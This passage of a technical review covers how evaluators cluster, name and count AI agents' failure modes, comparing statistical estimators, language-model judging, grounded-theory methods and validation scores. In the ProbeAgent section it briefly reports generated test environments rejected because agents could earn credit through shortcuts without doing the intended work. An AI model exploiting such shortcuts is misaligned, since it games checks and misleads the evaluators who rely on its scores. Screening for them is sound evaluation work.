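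So far the set of failures has been fixed, but an evaluation that keeps running often finds a few common failure modes and a long tail of modes with one or two cases each. A Dirichlet process mixture is a mixture model with no fixed number of components. Before it takes the content of the failures into account, it gives the next failure after *n* others a probability of α ÷ (α + *n*) of starting a new cluster, and a probability of *m* ÷ (α + *n*) of joining a given cluster with *m* members. The expected number of clusters is

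Σ α ÷ (α + *i*) ≈ α ln(1 + *n*/α)

where *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1. With α = 5, the model expects about 27 clusters among 1,000 failures, 39 among 10,000 and 50 among 100,000.

This growth is an assumption of the model, so seeing it in the results isn't evidence of a long tail. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that even when the data come from a single normal distribution, the probability the model assigns to one cluster goes to zero as the data grow. *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) explains that moving one item into its own cluster barely changes the likelihood, while the prior favours the extra cluster. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) shows that putting a prior on α, instead of fixing it, favours fewer clusters as the data grow.

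The large clusters are more reliable than the number of clusters. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) studies data that come from *K* components of the shape the model assumes. The number of clusters still grows with the logarithm of the number of items, but the share of items outside the *K* largest clusters shrinks towards zero. For failures this is only partly reassuring, because a tiny cluster could be a by-product of the model or a rare failure mode, and the two can't be distinguished by size.

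### The chance that the next failure is new

An evaluator deciding whether to stop testing may not need to know how many failure modes exist. It may be enough to know how likely the next failure is to belong to a mode that nobody has seen. I. J. Good published an estimate of this kind of probability in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

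*P*(next failure is new) ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of modes with exactly one case. If 1,000 failures include 300 single-case modes, the estimate is 30%. The reasoning is that if each of the 1,000 failures in turn had been the last to arrive, it would have been new in exactly those 300 cases. A Dirichlet process mixture with α = 5 would expect only about five single-case clusters. It would need an α of about 430 to expect 300, and its own probability of a new cluster would then also be 30%.

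The estimate is reliable only if the failures are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as future ones. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which it breaks down because every item appears several times in a row. Suppose each task has its own failure mode, and an agent fails each task either two or three times in a row, with equal probability. Almost no mode has a single case, so the estimate is close to zero. But each run averages 2.5 failures, so the chance that the next failure is new is about 40%. Counting each mode only once per task would avoid this mistake.

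The estimate also depends on sound grouping. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its estimates as upper bounds because leaving paraphrases in separate groups inflates the number of single cases. If 60 of the 300 single-case modes are reworded versions of common ones, the estimate falls from 30% to 24%. Merging different errors has the opposite effect and can make testing look more complete than it is. HDBSCAN's clusters can't be used directly because its minimum cluster size is at least two, so no cluster has a single case.

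Estimates of the total number of modes are even more sensitive to whether reworded cases are merged. The Chao1 estimator adds *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂) to the number of modes already seen, where *f*₁ is the number of modes with exactly one case and *f*₂ is the number with exactly two. With 500 modes seen, 300 of them once and 100 twice, the estimate is 950. If 60 of the modes seen once are reworded cases of common modes, merging them lowers the estimate to 728.

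Evaluators who check the estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks low enough also risk stopping when it is low only by chance. Li and colleagues developed an upper bound that stays valid however often evaluators check it. To compare the bound with a known probability, they treated 4,961 sessions from SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, as the entire population and drew from them at random. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the bound stayed above the true probability through 3,000 sessions, exceeding the 95% target. With perfect failure labels, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of an unseen failure was below 10%.

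That 10% is per session, not per failure. The probability started at about 15%, which must be roughly the share of sessions that fail, since every failure is new at the start. When it reaches 10%, about two thirds of failures would still fall into an unseen category. This isn't surprising with 538 narrow categories, and broader ones would have made the same agent look much better tested. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on what counts as unseen and doesn't account for how harmful an unseen failure might be.

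### Do more failures simply make more clusters?

In the ProbeLLM experiments on 12 models, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of clusters. They interpret this as a sign that models with higher error rates fail in more varied ways, and that the cluster count measures this variety rather than being an artifact.

The correlation could be an artifact of sample size. Every model had the same budget of 500 test questions, so a higher error rate also meant more failures to cluster. Suppose two models have the same 20 failure modes, each responsible for 2% of failures, and a mode forms a cluster once it has five cases. A model with 200 failures would have about seven clusters on average, and a model with 400 would have about 18, even though their failures are equally diverse.

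Huang and colleagues give cluster counts for four of the models in their main experiment:

| Model | Failures | Clusters | Clusters per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 4.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B had nearly twice as many clusters as DeepSeek V3.2, but it also had nearly twice as many failures. The number of failures doesn't fully explain the number of clusters, because Ministral 14B had only 32 more failures than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but seven more clusters. In a separate comparison of Mistral models, two with error rates of 57% and 81% both had 16 clusters.

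The number of clusters also depends on where the questions come from. GPT-5.2's failures formed five clusters in one set of runs, with an error rate of 29%, and ten clusters when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, with an error rate of 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on existing benchmark questions formed only two clusters, with an average of 114 failures each.

A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from every model, cluster them with the same settings, and average the number of clusters over many draws. Each draw could include 180 failures per model, since the model with the fewest in the main experiment had about 185. If the weaker models still had more clusters, that would be much better evidence that their failures are more diverse.

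### Keeping several levels

A hierarchy lets an evaluator keep several counts of failure modes, each at a different level of detail. HDBSCAN and single linkage build a hierarchy as they run, and Clio builds one from the names of its clusters. A manager can read the five broadest groups, while an engineer can open "file not delivered" and find the two kinds of missing report. Kleinberg's results also support some flexibility about the level of detail, because a method can satisfy scale invariance, richness and consistency together if consistency allows the new clusters to be a finer or coarser version of the old ones.

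Cutting the whole cluster hierarchy at one distance rarely gives equally useful modes, because some causes produce more varied failures than others. It makes more sense to go down each branch separately and stop when all the failures below that point need the same fix. Counts from two evaluations are then comparable only if both used the same stopping points.

A hierarchy also forces each failure into one branch. Run 4 of the unsaved reports, for example, failed because the agent misread an error code as a success. It belongs under "file not delivered" by outcome, but by cause it belongs with a run in which an agent misreads a declined payment as a completed one. Separate labels for outcome and cause would let an evaluator count it in both places.

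## Using a language model to decide which failures belong together

A distance-based algorithm can group two failures only if their descriptions lie close together. The descriptions of run 4 of the unsaved reports and a misread payment error may lie far apart, because one is about files and the other about money, although a reader would immediately see that both involve the same mistake. Some evaluators therefore have a language model read the descriptions and judge which failures share a cause.

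*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes two failures of an agent that operates everyday apps. In the first, the agent had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on Spotify, but it followed five and missed a sixth. In the second, it had to accept all pending Venmo payment requests from roommates and coworkers, but it accepted only two of ten. Both times it had looked at only part of the results and treated that part as the full list. A language model put both failures in the category "incomplete paginated search", even though the apps, tasks and actions were different.

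Failures with different causes can also have similar descriptions. "Computed the total but did not save the report" and "computed the total but could not save the report" differ by one word, but the first agent never tried to save and the second tried and failed. The two failures therefore need different repairs.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, which studies robots and vehicles, compares a language model with embedding similarity for matching explained failures to written failure modes. The language model's F1 score, which balances wrong matches against missed ones, was 85.5%. Assigning each failure to the mode with the most similar embedding scored 32.4%. The gap may be exaggerated, since the language model could choose several modes for one failure and the embedding method only one.

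### Cost, order and vague names

Judging every pair of failures quickly becomes expensive, because 1,000 failures form 499,500 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million. Even one call per item is expensive by the standards of Taxi, where Dar rated a generative model among the most expensive ways to sort steps. Pairwise judgements can also contradict each other. For example, a model may label A and B as sharing a cause, and B and C as sharing a cause, but not A and C.

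Sorting failures one at a time takes only one language model call per failure. Yuan and Qian do this in Forge, their system for improving prompts and creating training examples from failures. For each failure, the model reads the names and descriptions of the existing failure modes. It can assign the failure to one of them, create a new mode, or reword an existing mode and assign the failure to it. Yuan and Qian instruct the model to prefer existing modes.

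The result can depend on the order of the failures. Suppose run 1 stopped before saving, and in run 4 the agent misread an error code and declared the job done. Neither run left a file. If run 1 comes first and gets the mode "file not delivered", the model may put run 4 there too. If run 4 comes first, it may get the mode "treats an error as a success", which doesn't fit run 1, so the two failures end up in separate modes. Failures also stay in a mode after its description is reworded, even if the new description no longer fits them. An evaluator can check for both problems by shuffling the failures and repeating the process, or by sorting them all again once the list of modes is complete.

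Training examples generated from Forge's modes gave an average score of 68.2% on eight benchmarks, compared with 62.4% for examples generated from randomly chosen training tasks. Yuan and Qian didn't compare the modes with clusters, so the result doesn't show which way of grouping is better.

Language models also tend to choose names that are too broad. *The Collaboration Tax* requires names to describe observable behaviour, such as "moved without confirming layout", because its naming model could otherwise have called every failure of spatial coordination "verification". Naming failures separately can instead give the same failure several names. In the *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, "Lack of Final Answer" and "Missing Final Answer" were separate titles until clustering merged them.

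A judge can also inherit mistakes from the explanations it reads. If a language model gives two failed runs the same wrong explanation, a second model that reads only the explanations will conclude that the runs share a cause. Giving the second model the full logs helps only if it doesn't misread them in the same way. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that mixing models helps. The study measured how well panels of four language models agreed with human experts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A panel of models from different families scored 0.682, while four copies of GPT-5.4 scored 0.625. The copies may have repeated one another's errors, but the other models in the mixed panel may also just have been better at the task.

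### How ProbeAgent groups failures

In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues group failures by distance when the case is clear and use a language model when it is doubtful. They had a language model turn 14 tasks from 10 benchmarks into 347 new test environments, each with a checker and a reference solution, and tested 22 combinations of a model and its surrounding software. Of 1,451 rounds of building environments, 349 ended in rejection because the reference solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed, and another 638 because a reviewing model found a defect. The most common defect was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work.

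The agents' failed runs yielded 1,244 failures. For each one, a language model explained what the agent did wrong, when and under what condition, and what the agent should have done instead.

Huang and colleagues then group the failures as follows:

1. Embed each failure's summary and explanation, subtract the mean, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
2. Have a language model label a sample of pairs as the same mechanism or different ones. Set an upper threshold above which at least 90% of the sampled pairs are the same, and a lower one below which at least 98% are different.
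3. Link all pairs above the upper threshold and reject all pairs below the lower one. Between the two, ask the model only about pairs of near neighbours, using each failure's 15 nearest, and link those it accepts.
4. Split any group of linked failures that isn't similar enough inside compared with its surroundings.
5. Write a description that fits every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. If the model can't produce one, leave the group unresolved.

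On a set of 961 failures, the model judged 7,449 uncertain pairs, or 1.6% of the 461,280 possible pairs.

Step 4 is there to prevent the chaining that can also merge DBSCAN's clusters. For a group *K*, let *d*_in be the average similarity over all pairs of members, and let *d*_out be the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside. The group survives if

*d*_in(*K*) − *d*_out(*K*) ≥ μ

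where μ is the similarity margin, which the evaluator chooses. If a group fails this test, ProbeAgent removes its weakest links until it falls into two parts, then tests each part again.

Suppose four agents make different mistakes with a report, and their failures have these similarities:

| | Empty report | Total missing | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Empty report | | 0.65 | 0.40 |
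| Total missing | | | 0.80 |

If pairs with a similarity above 0.6 are linked, the four failures form a chain with an average similarity of 0.525. If the most similar outside failure has a similarity of 0.55 to one of them, subtracting that from the average gives a negative difference, and the group fails the test. Removing the weakest link, 0.65, leaves two pairs, each with an average similarity of 0.80. The nearest outsider to each pair has a similarity of 0.65, so the difference is 0.15 and both pairs pass with a margin of 0.02.

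The rule can also break up groups that belong together, because one close outsider is enough to make a group fail. If the middle similarity were 0.79 instead of 0.65, the group of four would still fail, and each of the remaining pairs would have a difference of only 0.01, so all four failures would end up alone.

### Which parts of ProbeAgent matter

To measure accuracy, Huang and colleagues hold back a quarter of the failures before grouping. A language model then reads the finished group descriptions and assigns each held-back failure to one group or none. A second check tests whether each assigned failure has the same mechanism as the first member of its group. Agreement is the share of assigned failures that pass this check.

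They repeated this on the 961 failures with parts of the method changed:

| Variant | Uncertain pairs judged | Groups | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7,449 | 505 | 91.8% |
| No similarity constraint (step 4) | 7,449 | 23 | 78.0% |
| 5 nearest neighbours instead of 15 | 2,614 | 506 | 93.3% |
| 30 nearest neighbours | 14,297 | 505 | 92.4% |
| One similarity threshold for all pairs | 0 | 500 | 92.1% |

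Without the constraint, chaining produced the group of 650 failures mentioned earlier, and agreement in a second evaluation fell from 91.4% to 70.7%.

The last row is more surprising, because deciding every pair by similarity alone, without the language model judging uncertain pairs, worked as well as the full method. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is less than one failure, since at most about 240 failures were held back. The same language model also does the scoring, which should favour groups built on its own judgements, yet those judgements brought no visible gain.

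The language model still mattered, because it had written the explanations that the embeddings represent, and those explanations name the cause and the correction. Much of the useful judgement probably went into writing them, which fits the earlier finding from InfEmbed that a good representation matters more than the choice of clustering algorithm. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore improve the explanations before paying for thousands of comparisons.

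The agreement scores call for caution because the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, writes the explanations and descriptions, judges the pairs, assigns the held-back failures and confirms the assignments. Agreement of 91.8% therefore mainly shows that the model is consistent with itself. The scores also exclude failures that match no description, so a method can raise its score by leaving hard cases unassigned.

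### Broad groups or narrow ones

The similarity margin controls how finely ProbeAgent divides the failures. On all 1,244 of them, Huang and colleagues compared two settings:

| | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 659 | 565 |
| Groups with only one failure | 75% | 64% |
| Groups with failures from several agent configurations | 13 | 27 |
| Failures in the largest group | 10 | 15 |
| Agreement | 89.3% | 88.5% |

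They chose a margin of 0.02 because it gave twice as many groups shared between configurations at almost the same agreement. This is a sensible trade because a group with one failure is not evidence of recurrence. A much larger margin is of little use. At 0.20, the smaller set of 961 failures split into 665 groups, and only 38 of them had more than one member.

Even at 0.02, 361 failures (29% of the total) were each left in a group of their own. Huang and colleagues used HDBSCAN in ProbeLLM, and it classed about 32% to 51% of points as noise. The two systems worked on different failures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but replacing HDBSCAN didn't remove the problem of failures that fit nowhere. Of the 565 groups, 536 got a description that passed step 5, so many of these "failure modes" describe a single case.

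Huang and colleagues also compared the groups with eight fixed categories on the 961 failures. Like the "incomplete" failures mentioned earlier, failures in other categories were spread over many groups, with failures to follow instructions in 107 groups and failures of verification in 102. The median category had 94 failures, while the median group had one. The groups are more specific, but this comparison can't show that they are more accurate, because splitting every category at random would also produce small groups.

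### Human ratings and repeated errors

The human ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on GPT-5.6-sol's judgments. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 30 held-out failures that had been assigned to a description. They paired each failure with its assigned description and with a similar one from another group. Two annotators judged all 60 pairs without knowing which ones contained the assigned description. They could consult the full run, so they had a chance to notice a wrong explanation.

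One annotator accepted 28 of the 30 assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90.0%. Each correctly rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83.3%. With only 30 failures, an acceptance rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 98%. The ratings also measure only whether a description fits a failure, and runs 1 and 3 of the unsaved reports could fit the same description despite having different causes.

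Running the agent on new tasks with the same suspected trigger, as described earlier, tests the cause more directly. A language model still decides whether the new error matches the original, but the agent has to make the error again.

Only 161 of the 565 final groups contain a failure linked to such a test, and only 33 have a result that counts as recurring behaviour. Seven groups draw on more than one test, and in four of those the tests had different outcomes. Tests of failures with a shared cause should usually agree, so this is weak evidence that some groups mix causes, although tests on three or so tasks can also differ by chance. Some failures may also come from flaws in the tasks. A manual check of 20 generated environments found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

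### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

ProbeAgent groups failures using both embeddings and a language model's judgement. Other researchers have compared conventional clustering algorithms with language models that do all the grouping, and two of these comparisons reached opposite conclusions.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* compares two ways of grouping 100 simulated kitchen-robot failures that experts had sorted into eight modes. In the first, one model explains each failure and a second sorts the explanations into modes. The second model repeats the sorting several times with reworded prompts, then reconciles the resulting lists of modes into one. The alternative is BERTopic, which embeds the explanations, clusters them by density and describes each cluster by its typical words.

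To score the results, a language model rates the similarity of every discovered mode to every expert mode from 0 to 1. Precision is the average of each discovered mode's best match, and coverage is the average of each expert mode's best match. The overall score is their harmonic mean.

| Method | Precision | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic with names written by a language model | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
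| Language model, single run | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Language model, combined runs | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

The combined runs beat plain BERTopic by 0.262, but about two thirds of that gap comes from how the clusters were named. BERTopic described one cluster with words such as "the", "water", "to" and "mug", which are hard to match with anything. When a language model named BERTopic's clusters, BERTopic scored higher than a single run of the language model.

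The scoring is also lenient. BERTopic had only four clusters for the eight expert modes, yet the named version reached a coverage of 0.875, because one broad cluster can be the best match for several modes. The scores compare only the modes' names and descriptions, so a method that lists the right eight modes could put the wrong failures in them without lowering its score.

Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) favours conventional clustering. Atla, which builds tools for evaluating agents, had language models write a critique of each faulty step in agents' runs, then compared two methods of finding patterns in the critiques. One put many critiques into a single prompt and asked for patterns. The other embedded the critiques, clustered them and had a language model describe each cluster. Atla tuned both to return between five and ten patterns.

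The single prompt scored 54.7% for how specific its patterns were, compared with 87.5% for the clustering method. For example, the single prompt returned "inappropriate handoffs", while clustering separated handoffs to an agent that didn't exist from failures to hand a case to a support agent. The scores came from a language model that Atla had aligned with three annotators' criteria, though its recall on their small test set was only 0.714.

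The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Robot failures | Atla |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model method | Several runs, then reconciled | One prompt |
| Names in the clustering method | Typical words, or written by a language model | Written by a language model |
| Measure of success | Similarity to the experts' modes | Specificity |

In the most comparable tests from both studies, a language model's single attempt at grouping failures did worse than embedding-based clusters that a language model had named. In the robot study, the model could do better by making several attempts and reconciling them, at least with 100 short explanations. These tests don't establish that this works with many thousands, which may not fit into one prompt. For a collection of that size, it makes more sense to cluster first, then have a language model name the clusters and correct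 their boundaries.

Neither measure shows whether the failures in a group share a cause. A specific pattern can still be wrong, and so can the text it is based on. Human reviewers accepted only 64.3% of the critiques from Atla's model, and a language model judged that 76% of the robot explanations matched the experts' reasons.

### Building categories by reading

Categories can also come from reading the runs, without clustering. Social scientists have built categories this way from interviews and documents since the 1960s, using a method called grounded theory. A researcher labels incidents in the text, groups the labels into categories and revises the categories as more material comes in. The researcher stops at "saturation", when new material no longer produces new categories.

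Researchers developed MAST, the list of 14 multi-agent failure modes mentioned earlier, by manually analysing more than 150 traces, according to *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The modes cover system design, interaction between agents, and verification.

A list of failure modes made from other people's agents may miss the ones that matter in a particular project. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts that an early set of categories left out the failure modes that dominated the project's own traces, even though public lists covered related ones. It recommends labelling each run by the first error that materially reduced its chance of success. For example, if a plan sent all the later work to the wrong part of the program, the run should be labelled with the planning error.

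Fixed categories are also hard to apply consistently. Atla had experts mark the faulty steps in about 50 failed runs and choose a type for each error from a fixed list. Their agreement was 0.865 on where the errors were but only 0.094 on the error types, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.759 when the experts described each error in their own words and Atla sorted the descriptions into labels afterwards.

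Lu and colleagues automate grounded theory in AutoTraceGT. One language model reads a run in sections and attaches short labels, each with a quotation as evidence. A second groups the labels from a batch of runs into categories. A third compares these with the existing list and adds, merges, splits or flags categories. The process ends when two batches in a row add very little to the list. Every category links back to quotations, so a person can check the evidence for it.

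Lu and colleagues tested the categories on runs from three benchmarks for which other researchers had already written lists of failure types. These lists are separate from MAST. GPT-5 judged which categories matched those in the lists.

| Benchmark | Human-listed modes recovered | AutoTraceGT categories that match a human-listed mode | Runs whose human explanation was covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
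| GAIA (research questions) | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

Recovering most of the human-listed modes without seeing the lists is a good result. The middle column is harder to interpret because a category that matches nothing on the human list may be a discovery or a mistake. Some look like discoveries. In GAIA, for example, AutoTraceGT found agents that announced a change of plan and never carried it out, a failure the human list had no category for.

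Reaching saturation is weaker evidence that the list is complete. AutoTraceGT's instructions require merging a new category into an existing one whenever the two are compatible, which makes additions rarer even if the agents are still failing in new ways. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule isn't identical to saturation in the original sense.

The AutoTraceGT paper also tests whether its categories help predict failure from the early part of a run, comparing them with a list that a language model produced in a single step from a few example runs. Across four models and three benchmarks, AutoTraceGT's categories predicted better in seven of 12 comparisons, but the simpler list predicted better with all four models on Tau-Bench. Using both lists together predicted better than the simpler list alone in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so the longer procedure found something useful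 that the shorter one missed, but it didn't replace the shorter one.

Cemri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MAST, build a new list of failure modes for each system. Their method, AdaMAST, sorts failure modes by whether the repair requires changing the software around the agents, changing one agent's role, or supplying missing knowledge about the task. Before a list is accepted, four language models apply it to runs that weren't used to make it. If the models don't agree well enough, the method merges, adds or rewords categories and tries again. They point out that agreement between the models shows a list is consistent but doesn't establish that it is correct.

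The test of correctness used 117 runs that four software engineers had labelled with a hand-made list of 20 categories. A panel of language models agreed better with the engineers when it used AdaMAST's list (a kappa of 0.682) than when it used the engineers' own (0.516). The score covers only broad areas of failure, so it doesn't show that the detailed categories are right.

AdaMAST's practical advantage over MAST was small. When the coding agent SWE-agent checked its own work against a list of failure modes, it solved 35 of 50 tasks with AdaMAST's list and 34 with MAST's, compared with 30 when it reflected without a list. Claude Code, another coding agent, had success rates of 70.7% with AdaMAST's list and 67.3% with MAST's. A good general list may therefore be enough to start with.

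Custom lists also make systems harder to compare. Cemri and colleagues built lists for six kinds of task and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of categories they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 0.14, and it rose to 0.50 when they replaced the detailed categories with broad families. An evaluator who wants to compare two agents should therefore apply one list to both, or count only the broad families.

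## Testing whether clusters match real causes

A list of failure modes can be specific, consistent and easy to apply, and still be wrong about why the failures happened. Evaluators have five main ways to check, given here roughly in order from least to most informative about causes. They can measure how compact and well separated the clusters are, check whether the clusters persist when the data changes slightly, plant known causes and count how many the method recovers, ask people what the members of a cluster have in common, or fix the supposed cause and see whether the failures stop. Planting causes fits this order least well, because it tests the clustering method rather than the clusters it finds in real failures.

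### Compact and well-separated clusters

An internal score uses only the clusters and the distances between failures. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) note in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* that evaluators usually have to rely on internal scores because nobody knows the true causes.

The silhouette favours round clusters because it relies on average distances. In a long cluster, the average distance between members is large even if every failure has close neighbours. In the example of two errors 1 apart, each spread across topics from 0 to 10, grouping by error gives an average silhouette of about 0.07. Splitting the topic range at 5, which puts both errors in each cluster, gives about 0.59.

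Density-based clustering validation, or DBCV, which David Moulavi and colleagues introduced in 2014, replaces the averages with links between neighbours. A cluster's score is

*V* = (*s* − *l*) ÷ max(*s*, *l*)

where *l* is the longest link needed to connect the cluster's members through one another, and *s* is the shortest distance to another cluster. DBCV adjusts these distances for local density, much as HDBSCAN does. Without that adjustment, if neighbouring failures on each line are 0.1 apart, grouping by error scores (1 − 0.1) ÷ 1 = 0.9. Cutting the lines in the middle scores −0.9, because each cluster then needs a link of length 1 to join its two halves but lies only 0.1 from the other cluster. The overall score weights each cluster by its share of all the failures, noise points included, so a method can't raise it by leaving most failures out.

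DBCV removes the preference for round clusters, but like the silhouette, it doesn't measure whether clusters match causes. If the two lines were two topics, and position along a line depended on the type of error, grouping by topic would score the same 0.9.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement*, used the silhouette on failures of language-model workflows, which are graphs whose nodes are model calls, tool calls and checks. Their system, CE-Graph, clusters a workflow's failures with a Gaussian mixture, edits the workflow to fix the largest cluster, and repeats. Failures had a silhouette of 0.42 in CE-Graph's workflows and 0.11 in those of AFlow, an earlier system. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that failures form recurring patterns, such as calculation errors and misused software interfaces.

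The two scores are for failures from two different systems, and the study doesn't compare either set of clusters with known causes. The signature could also produce separate clusters by itself. It joins an embedding of the error message to a code for the node that failed, with a 1 for that node and 0 for every other. Suppose the message embeddings have length 1 and any two messages have a cosine similarity of 0.7, so the messages contain no groups. The squared distance between two failures is then 0.6 at the same node and 2.6 at different nodes. Grouping by node gives a silhouette of 1 − √(0.6 ÷ 2.6), or about 0.52, which is higher than CE-Graph's.

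An agent that misreads error codes at two nodes would therefore produce two well-separated clusters with the same cause, while a node that fails for three reasons could produce one compact cluster. The study's other numbers should also be read with some caution. According to notes under two of its tables, CE-Graph's results on new models and datasets are projections that must be replaced with real data.

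### Clusters that survive resampling

To test stability, an evaluator can draw several random samples of, say, 80% of the failures, cluster each sample, and compare the results on the failures they share. The adjusted Rand index from the handwritten-digit example can measure the agreement. It counts pairs of failures:

ARI = (*a* − *PQ*/*N*) ÷ ((*P* + *Q*)/2 − *PQ*/*N*)

where *N* is the number of pairs, *P* is the number that the first grouping puts together, *Q* is the number that the second puts together, and *a* is the number that both do. *PQ*/*N* is the value of *a* expected by chance, which is why unrelated groupings score about 0.

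An unstable cluster is a poor candidate for a failure mode, but a stable one may still be wrong. In the artificial data, k-means with two clusters puts the boundary near 5.9, and it would do so in almost any large random sample. The clusters would therefore be stable, but one of them would still mix the rare failures with hundreds of common ones.

Resampling also makes rare failure modes look unstable, even when they are real. If a mode has five cases and the minimum cluster size is 5, it can form a cluster only in samples that include all five. If each sample contains 80% of the data, only about a third of samples will include them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

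Evaluators can vary other choices in the same way, as Huang and colleagues did with HDBSCAN's settings in ProbeLLM. Zhang and colleagues changed the model that embeds the error messages. The new clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.87 or 0.92 with the original ones. Both values are high, but every version kept the same node codes, which may account for much of the agreement.

### Purity, coverage and the adjusted Rand index

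If the true causes are known, an evaluator can compare the clusters with them directly. A cluster's purity is the share of its members that have the cluster's most common cause. Coverage is the share of known causes that at least one cluster captures. The evaluator has to choose what counts as capturing a cause. In the table below, a cluster captures a cause if at least 90% of its members have that cause. The table uses six failures, three with cause A and three with cause B.

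| Clusters | Average purity | Coverage | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, BBB | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| A, A, A, B, B, B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| AAAB, BB | 87.5% | 50% | 0.32 |
| AAABBB | 50% | 0% | 0 |

When every failure is its own cluster, purity and coverage are both perfect, even though the method has grouped nothing. The adjusted Rand index is zero in that case because no pair of failures shares a cluster. For the clusters AAAB and BB, where each letter marks a failure's cause, there are 15 pairs of failures, of which 7 share a cluster, 6 share a cause, and 4 share both. By chance, 7 × 6 ÷ 15 = 2.8 pairs would share both. The index uses the average of 7 and 6, which is 6.5, as the maximum, so it equals (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32.

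The adjusted Rand index can be too strict for failure analysis. In the artificial data, the four k-means clusters have 100% purity and coverage, but the index is only 0.16 because they split the common failures. With two clusters, which hide the rare failures among common ones, it is 0.06. The four-cluster result is much more useful, but both score low because the index is computed from pairs, and most pairs come from the large group.

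### Ninety-nine pipelines and 29 planted causes

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) uses purity and coverage to compare 99 ways of clustering the failures of six neural networks for cars. Four networks use simulated images to detect a driver's gaze direction, closed eyes or head position, or children left alone in a car. The other two use road photographs to predict the steering angle or the positions of other cars.

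The researchers planted nine kinds of fault:

- a hand, mask, sunglasses or eyeglasses on the driver's face
- image noise, blur, darkness or the wrong scale
- an unfamiliar object on the back seat

They altered only images that a network had handled correctly, so that the alteration caused the failure. Each network got four to eight of the faults, for a total of 29 planted causes. For image classifiers, each fault affected ten images from every class, so a method could not find the faults just by grouping images by class. The researchers also mixed in unaltered images on which the networks had failed.

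Each pipeline combined one of 11 ways of turning an image into numbers, one of three options for reducing the dimensions (UMAP, principal component analysis or none), and one of three clustering algorithms (k-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN). An automatic version of the elbow method chose *k* between 5 and 35 for k-means. A similar rule set DBSCAN's radius, and the silhouette score determined its minimum number of neighbours.

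The choice of image representation had the largest effect on purity. Pipelines that used general-purpose image models without further training had a median purity of 80%. When the researchers trained these models further on a network's test images, median purity fell to about 40% with the density-based algorithms and 27% with k-means. The images used for this training contained no planted faults, so the models probably learned to represent other differences. Among the pipelines without further training, a statistical analysis found no clear effect of the clustering algorithm on purity.

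The algorithm mattered more for coverage, especially of rare causes. The table shows five of the best pipelines, none of which used extra training. The last two columns come from a second experiment with 60 sets of images, in which the frequency of each cause varied. A cause counts as rare if it accounts for less than 18% of a set, the median share.

| Image model, reduction and algorithm | Purity | Causes captured (of 29) | Clusters | Purity, rare causes | Coverage, rare causes |
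|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 | 94% | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 | 91% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, none, HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 24 | 284 | 79% | 66% |
| VGG-16, none, k-means | 93.2% | 17 | 19 | 76% | 51% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, k-means | 91.0% | 20 | 24 | 70% | 46% |

The pipeline in the top row averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage across the six networks. Attaoui and colleagues present these as their headline results and recommend the pipeline because it also did well on rare causes, though no pipeline did well on causes that made up less than 5% of a set.

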